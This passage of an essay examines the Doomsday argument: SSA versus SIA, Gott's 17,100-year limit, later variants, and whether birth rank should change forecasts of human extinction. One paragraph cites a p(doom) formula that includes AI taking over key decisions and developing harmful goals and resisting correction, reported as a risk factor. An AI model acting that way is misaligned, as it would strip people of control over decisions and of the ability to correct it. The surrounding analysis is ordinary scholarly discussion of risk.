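Leslie accepted the 75% if the experiment was repeated many times, but not if it took place only once. This distinction is hard to defend for the buildings, because all 303 volunteers existed beforehand and most of them might have slept through the experiment. It makes more sense for God's coin toss, because if God tosses many times, both large and small groups exist and most people belong to large ones, whereas if he tosses once, only one group ever exists. The sleeping volunteers are supposed to represent possible people who are never born, but they are real, so the buildings example can't show that possible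 people should count.

Betting doesn't settle the single toss either. Suppose heads creates ten people and tails creates one. Guessing heads looks like a good policy, because if everyone does it, either ten people are right or one is wrong. Bostrom considered this as an argument for SIA and rejected it, because the number of other people who would share your success is not evidence about the coin. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further and argues that purely self-locating credences, which concern who or where you are, merely encode practical goals when you act on them. Adlam also denies that indifference between possible locations is a basic principle of rationality. On this view, rationality doesn't require anyone to adopt either row of the table.

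### When other observers exist anyway

Bostrom came to think that the number of people who exist regardless of the result is what matters, and that repetition was a distraction. Suppose a thousand people already exist, and a coin toss adds ten more on heads or one more on tails. The added people make up about 1% of the population on heads and 0.1% on tails. If you learn that you are one of them, SSA by itself makes heads about ten times as probable as tails. If you then learn that you were the first person added, the odds return almost to even. Without the original thousand, learning that you were first would have lowered the probability of heads from 50% to 9%.

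The original thousand are outsiders, and they do for SSA most of what SIA would otherwise do. If the reference class contains R outsiders, the ratio of likelihoods for a given birth rank is

(R + larger total) / (R + smaller total)

With 200 quadrillion observers elsewhere in the universe, the earlier ratio of 1,000 falls to about 1.001, so a 5% prior for the smaller total stays at 5%. The full shift therefore requires a reference class with no outsiders, a condition Bostrom called the no-outsider requirement.

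Olum finds it very strange that humanity's prospects should depend on whether aliens exist in regions that can never affect us. Ćirković would rather abandon the requirement. He argues that modern cosmology gives us reason to expect infinitely many observers, so the requirement would undermine anthropic reasoning altogether. But the weakening follows from SSA if the reference class includes aliens. Avoiding it requires leaving them out, and Ćirković is willing to accept what he calls a modest form of anthropocentrism.

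### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a fundamental theory to two candidates that they consider about equally plausible. Under T1 the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and under T2 a trillion trillion trillion. A simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother, because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely than T1.

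SIA supports the philosopher, and birth rank doesn't cancel that support because nobody knows their rank among all observers in the universe. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, replied that the Doomsday argument can work without a rank, in which case the second step would cancel the first after all. His version needs a property that you know you have and that the same number of observers would have under either theory. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* objects that the property must include everything you know about yourself. T1 has only a trillion trillion observers who could fit such complete descriptions, so if T2 is true, at most one observer in a trillion can have a description that is equally common under both theories.

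Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories start out equally probable. He suggests that they may not, because a theory's prior might need to be inversely proportional to the size of the universe it describes. He compares this to a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. You refuse, and you would still refuse if the stranger promised ten million, so your confidence in being paid must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises.

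In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković find the comparison weak. They point out that scientists prefer theories with fewer independent assumptions, not theories with less matter, and that cosmologists readily consider infinite universes. They also describe a sequel in which a penalty for size makes no difference. By 2200 the candidates are T3 and T4, which describe universes of equal size, but T4 has a trillion times the density of observers. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 on T4 and loses when an experiment favors T3. The experiment has only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, yet he still puts the probability of T3 at about one in a million and bets again.

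Penalizing theories for having more observers would block his conclusion, but it would also cancel SIA and bring back the Doomsday argument. Bostrom and Ćirković conclude that SIA is "a blind alley". They reject the Doomsday argument too, relying on Bostrom's theory of observer-moments. The objection is stronger if the number of observers has no upper limit, because any theory with infinitely many observers and a prior above zero would become certain, at least for someone who didn't know their birth rank.

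Adelstein accepts that SIA favours an infinite population, and even one that includes every possible person. In response to the presumptuous philosopher, Adelstein notes that nobody should be completely certain of SIA, so the experiment would still be worth doing. This is true, but it does little to defend SIA, because the reason for doing the experiment is that SIA might be wrong. A better reply is that SSA can be just as presumptuous. If archaeologists found strong evidence that quadrillions of people like us lived in prehistory, SSA alone would imply that you should doubt the evidence, because you would be unlikely to have been born so late.

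Adelstein's positive case concerns future events. Suppose a device will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 is 47. Using the totals from earlier, 200 billion people will have lived if the world is destroyed and 200 trillion if it isn't. SSA alone turns the odds of a 47 from 1:49 into 1,000:49, so you should be about 95% confident of a 47. With SIA you stay at 2%. SIA can make you confident that unlikely past events happened if they led to more people, but it does not let the later consequences of a future event change that event's probability in this way. Ćirković answers similar examples by distinguishing the physical chance of an event from the credence an observer should have in it. That removes any suggestion that future births affect the device, but 95% is still a strange credence to have in one result of a draw you know to be fair.

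Adelstein also claims that everyone who rejects SIA must accept such results. This argument uses the same reasoning as the amnesia chamber and has the same weakness, since it doesn't obviously apply to people who have always known roughly when they live.

### Fair dice and unknown chances

Leslie conceded part of this point about future events. He imagined people in a small room while God throws two dice. Unless the dice land double six, God will fill another room with ninety thousand times as many people. Leslie says that being in the small room leaves the probability of double six at one in thirty-six if you know that the dice are fair and that nothing yet determines how they will land. But if you suspect that the dice are loaded, being in the small room is evidence that they favour double six.

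The compromise in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, which raised the probability of an early end from 50% to only 86%, builds on this difference. With the same two totals as before, if a fraction x of human-like species die out early, the fraction of all their members who are among the first 200 billion of their species is

1 / (1,000 − 999x)

You multiply your prior for each value of x by this factor. The average of x under the resulting distribution is your new probability that humanity will end early. The table gives the results for priors that all have an average of 50%.

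| Prior belief about the fraction x | Posterior for an early end |
|---|---|
| Exactly one half | 50% |
| Probably near one half | 66% |
| Every value equally probable | 86% |
| Probably near 0 or near 1 | 95% or 97%, depending on the exact prior |
| Either exactly 0 or exactly 1 | 99.9% |

The first row gives the result of SIA, and the last gives the urn calculation. Both come from extreme priors. In the first, you are certain of the chance of an early end, as with a fair coin. In the last, you are certain that either all species end early or none do. The proposal also does not favour T2 over T1, because they are rival theories, not possible results of a known chance process.

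The paper offers its priors only as illustrations, although it suggests that Carter would have preferred one concentrated near 0 and 1. That prior would leave a long future with a probability of just a few percent. But humans are the only species of this kind we have observed, and our history isn't over, so we have very little evidence for choosing one row over another.

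## What the argument does to an estimate of extinction risk

If you accept SSA, reject SIA and treat yourself as a sample from all humans, you adjust your priors for total births by dropping totals smaller than your birth rank, dividing each remaining prior by its total and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. You convert births into years only after this adjustment, using a forecast of future birth rates.

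With totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, the odds on the smaller one always rise a thousandfold, but where they end up depends on the prior:

| Prior for 200 billion | Posterior for 200 billion |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| One in a million | 0.1% |

Someone who starts out almost certain of a long future can therefore remain almost certain of it.

By Our World in Data's count of births so far, the smaller total leaves 83 billion births to come, which would take about 640 years at 130 million a year. Other estimates of the birth rate make little difference. *Scientific American*'s "Can math predict the end of humanity?" (June 2026) uses 132 million, and "Apocalypse Now?" (2016), by the cosmologist Fergus Simpson, uses 140 million, which would shorten the period to about 590 years. The larger total would take about 1.5 million years to reach. The 98% in the table is therefore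 the probability that humanity ends in about six centuries, not that it ends within your lifetime.

Comparing only two totals also exaggerates the result. Here is an invented case with three, again at 130 million births a year:

| Total births | Time left | Prior | Posterior under SSA | Posterior under SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 billion | 77 years | 10% | 57% | 10% |
| 1 trillion | 6,800 years | 60% | 43% | 60% |
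| 200 trillion | 1.5 million years | 30% | 0.1% | 30% |

If you left out the middle total and gave 200 trillion a prior of 90%, the same 10% prior for the smallest total would rise to 99.4%. Including a trillion makes such a difference because it is only about eight times the smallest total, so the argument favours the smallest total over it much less strongly than over 200 trillion. In both calculations, 200 trillion ends up with almost no probability.

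### How a small total could allow a long future

The argument limits the total number of births rather than how long humanity survives. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom points out that humanity could survive for a very long time with a small total number of births if its population shrank. If births fell to a million a year, the remaining 83 billion would take 83,000 years. Much longer lives could have the same effect by reducing the number of births needed to sustain a population. But Simpson notes that longer lives don't have this effect if you sample observer-moments instead of people, because a longer life contains more moments.

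*The Doomsday Argument* also considers successors who evolve from humans, or are engineered by them, and differ enough to fall outside the reference class. A small total would then suggest when humans will be replaced, which need not be a catastrophe. If there will be infinitely many humans, everyone is infinitely early in some sense, and Bostrom finds it unclear what the argument then amounts to. Dividing by an infinite total would give that future a probability of zero however good the evidence for it, so the procedure doesn't sensibly apply.

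### Gott's method and the 17,100-year limit

Gott's version of the argument does not use priors. If you observe something at a moment that isn't special, there is a 95% chance that you are seeing it during the middle 95% of its existence. When that period starts, 2.5% of its existence has passed and 39 times as much is still to come, and when it ends, 97.5% has passed and 1/39 as much remains. The 95% interval for its remaining lifetime therefore runs from 1/39 of its age to 39 times its age, and the 50% interval from a third of its age to three times its age.

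Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His method gave a 50% chance that it would last between 2.67 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. In 1993 he predicted limits for the runs of 44 New York stage shows. According to Scientific American, which cites Gott's 2001 book, all 37 shows that had closed by then did so within his limits. These successes are less impressive than they sound, because the upper end of a 95% interval is more than 1,500 times the lower end.

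For humanity, Gott counts births instead of years because the population has grown so much. Bischoff (2026) explained the resulting limit of 17,100 years in *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, published in Scientific American in June 2026. You have a 95% chance of being among the last 95% of all humans. If you are, the 117 billion births so far make up at least a twentieth of all births, so the total is at most 2.34 trillion. That leaves at most 2.223 trillion births, which would take 17,100 years at 130 million a year.

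The 17,000-year figure is an upper limit, though it is easily mistaken for a predicted date. By the same reasoning, humanity has a 50% chance of ending within 900 years, the time another 117 billion births would take. The 17,000-year limit also assumes a constant birth rate. The births it allows for would take a little over 500 years if they grew by 1% a year, or 171,000 years if they fell to 13 million a year.

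Bostrom's main criticism is that Gott's method ignores everything else you know. If you belong to a group that has loaded a truck with explosives to blow up Stonehenge tonight, you shouldn't estimate how long Stonehenge will last from its age alone. Gott could restrict the method to cases where you have no other relevant information, but then it wouldn't apply to humanity. Bostrom also objects that Gott, like the finder of Olum's radioactive nucleus, overlooks that you're more likely to come across things that last longer.

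Gott supplied a prior in 1994, as Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, explains. It makes the probability of a total N proportional to 1/N, so that every tenfold range of totals is equally probable. Multiplying by the likelihood, which is also 1/N, and rescaling gives a posterior density for a person of birth rank r of

r/N² for N at least as large as r, and 0 otherwise.

The probability that N exceeds 20r is then exactly 1/20, which reproduces the 17,100-year limit. With a prior proportional to 1/N², the limit would be about 4.5 times your birth rank, or roughly 3,100 more years. Applying SIA to Gott's prior would give no limit, because the posterior would be proportional to 1/N and could not be rescaled to add up to one. Benétreau-Dupin proposes representing ignorance about N by a family of priors, which seems more honest than choosing one and presenting its limit as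 a consequence of birth rank.

### Versions designed to withstand SIA

Simpson claims that his version works with or without SIA. He imagines many urns, one for each planet with observers, and numbers the balls in each from 1 upwards. Someone pours all the balls together and draws one. Out of a million balls, 100,000 carry the number 7 if each urn held ten balls, but only 1,000 do if each urn held a thousand. Drawing a 7 therefore favours the small urns by 100 to 1, and the ratio is the same with a billion balls. SIA favours a larger number of balls overall, which could come from more urns as easily as from bigger ones, so Simpson concludes that it does not affect the estimate of an urn's size.

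This conclusion depends on holding the total number of balls fixed, so that larger urns must be fewer. If there are instead 1,000 urns whatever their size, each with one ball numbered 7, there are 1,000 sevens in either case. Larger urns then mean more balls overall, and SIA cancels the shift as usual. In Simpson's version, SIA fails to cancel the shift only if planets with long-lived civilisations are correspondingly rarer. It seems more natural to suppose that the number of planets where observers evolve doesn't depend on how long those observers survive.

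Simpson's forecast has the same form as Gott's posterior. If B more people are born by some date, the probability that humanity will have ended by then is

B / (B + r)

He takes r to be about 100 billion, allows for a factor-of-three error either way, and assumes 140 million births a year. This gives a 13% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 50% chance within about 700 years. He summarises the risk over this century as roughly 0.2% a year. With r at 117 billion and 130 million births a year, the formula gives about an 8% chance of extinction from now to 2100.

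In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, Austin Gerig accepts the reasoning behind SIA but tries to recover the shift. He treats existing people as random picks from an enormous but finite pool of possible people. In the four theories he compares, there is either one civilisation or a vast number of them, and civilisations have either ten members or a million. Whatever their size, you almost certainly don't exist if there is only one civilisation, and almost certainly do if there are enough to use up nearly the whole pool. With that many civilisations, your existence no longer favours large ones over small ones, but being born seventh in yours still favours small ones by 100,000 to 1. Starting from equal priors, the theory of many small civilisations ends up with a probability of 99.999%. Gerig concludes that nearly all civilisations, including ours, die out before producing trillions of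 people.

The paper concedes in a footnote that the argument fails if actual people are always far fewer than possible ones. Gerig puts the number of possible people at 2 to the power of a million billion. Reality would have to be vastly larger than the observable universe to contain that many people. Some cosmologists think it is, but the argument gives anyone who doubts this no reason to change their estimate of extinction risk.

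In *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen replaces birth rank with importance, which he measures by the largest expected difference a person could make to the value of human history. Many people think that we live in a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet secured its future by spreading to other planets. If so, people alive now can affect the whole future in a way that later generations can't. Mogensen supposes that 10 billion people live through this period and that nobody else is as important. They make up 10% of humanity if 100 billion people ever live, but only 0.01% if 100 trillion do. Finding yourself among them is therefore 1,000 times as likely if the total is the smaller one, which raises a 5% prior probability of that total to 98.1%.

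Mogensen rejects the birth-rank version. He argues that before considering your rank, you already know that you are "here now", in a place and time occupied by one person whichever total is correct. Under SSA, being here now favours the smaller total, and SIA cancels this effect. Being here now also implies that you were born early enough to exist on either hypothesis, so learning your exact rank adds nothing. But it doesn't imply that you are important. Mogensen concludes that learning that you are important shifts the estimate further towards the smaller total, and that SIA can't cancel this second shift because it has already been used to cancel the first.

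This seems to count the same evidence twice. Whichever total is correct, exactly one person is both in your place and as important as you are. Under SSA, the two facts together therefore favour the smaller total only once, by the ratio of the totals, and SIA cancels that shift. Mogensen suggests a different way out, becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future. We would then not be unusually important, even if our century were unusually dangerous.

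### Adjusting a published estimate

Current estimates of extinction risk usually start from possible causes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the mean estimate on the forecasting platform Metaculus was 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. Estimates by individual AI researchers ranged from under 0.01% to over 95%. Growiec and Prettner's own formula combines the probabilities that AI will outperform people at all economically valuable work, that it will take over the main decisions, and that it will either have harmful goals from the start or develop them later and resist correction. They don't mention birth rank when they discuss what numbers to use.

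The philosopher Toby Ord likewise estimated risks cause by cause in his book *The Precipice*. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. Mogensen remarks that very few people are persuaded by the original Doomsday argument, which may be reason enough for forecasters to leave it out. But the Metaculus average doesn't show how each forecaster reasoned. If some had already allowed for birth rank, adjusting the average would count it twice.

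If you want to apply the shift to the 5%, you can't simply multiply it by 1,000, which would give a probability of 5,000%. Multiplying the odds by 1,000 is also wrong, because that ratio belongs to a particular pair of totals. Extinction in 2100 would mean a total of about 127 billion births, but survival past 2100 is compatible with any larger total. The result depends on which of them you expect:

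| Total births if humanity survives past 2100 | What a 5% risk by 2100 becomes |
|---|---|
| 200 billion | 8% |
| 1 trillion | 29% |
| 200 trillion | 99% |

If you think several totals are possible, you have to average 1/N over all the futures in which humanity survives. In the invented case with three totals, that average has the same effect as a single total of about 1.5 trillion. The odds on extinction within 77 years therefore rise about twelvefold, although the largest total is more than 1,500 times the smallest. A forecast that stops at 2100 lacks the information needed for this calculation.

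Many forecasts also concern events that don't fix the total number of births. Metaculus includes near-extinction, from which a population could recover. Growiec and Prettner cite Ord's one-in-six estimate as a probability of extinction by 2100, but it covers existential catastrophes over the next hundred years. These include outcomes in which people survive with no prospect of regaining what they have lost, and trillions more people could be born afterwards.

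The argument also does not identify a cause of extinction, because it treats all histories with the same total number of humans alike, whatever ends them. If AI accounts for three percentage points of a 5% extinction risk and other causes for the other two, and all of them would end humanity at about the same time, AI still accounts for three fifths of the risk after the argument raises it.

In *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, Northcott doubts that birth rank should alter an estimate based on good evidence. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that has a 50% chance of wiping out humanity within days. Northcott thinks the argument would lower this estimate, because someone with a random birth rank is unlikely to be so close to the end. Gott's method would lower it, but dividing each hypothesis's prior probability by its total number of births would raise it. If survival meant a total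 of 200 trillion births, the 50% would become 99.9%. Under either method, the estimate for an identical asteroid heading for Mars would stay at 50%, although the astronomical evidence is the same. This difference is a serious objection to adjusting a well-supported estimate.

Northcott allows that birth rank could instead set your priors before you look at any evidence. He suspects that our knowledge of volcanoes, asteroids, wars and much else would by now have overwhelmed such priors. But he accepts that the order of the steps doesn't affect the arithmetic, and the 1/N factor doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates. Evidence can overwhelm it only by making an early end extremely improbable, as when the prior is one in a million.

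Northcott cites calculations in which Leslie uses the argument to raise the probability of an early end to humanity from 1% to 50% or even 99%. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) says that people who accept the argument will re-estimate the threats to humanity, including nuclear and biological warfare, new diseases, runaway warming and the replacement of humans by computers. He still thinks that humans might well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries, and he hopes that greater alarm will encourage precautions such as nuclear disarmament and a warning system for asteroids.

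Whether the shift makes precautions more worthwhile depends on the prior. If the possible totals are 200 billion and 200 trillion people, halving a 0.1% prior for the smaller total lowers its posterior from 50% to 33%, so a precaution that hardly seemed worth taking now looks very valuable. Halving a 5% prior lowers the posterior only from 98.1% to 96.2%, a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 without the argument.
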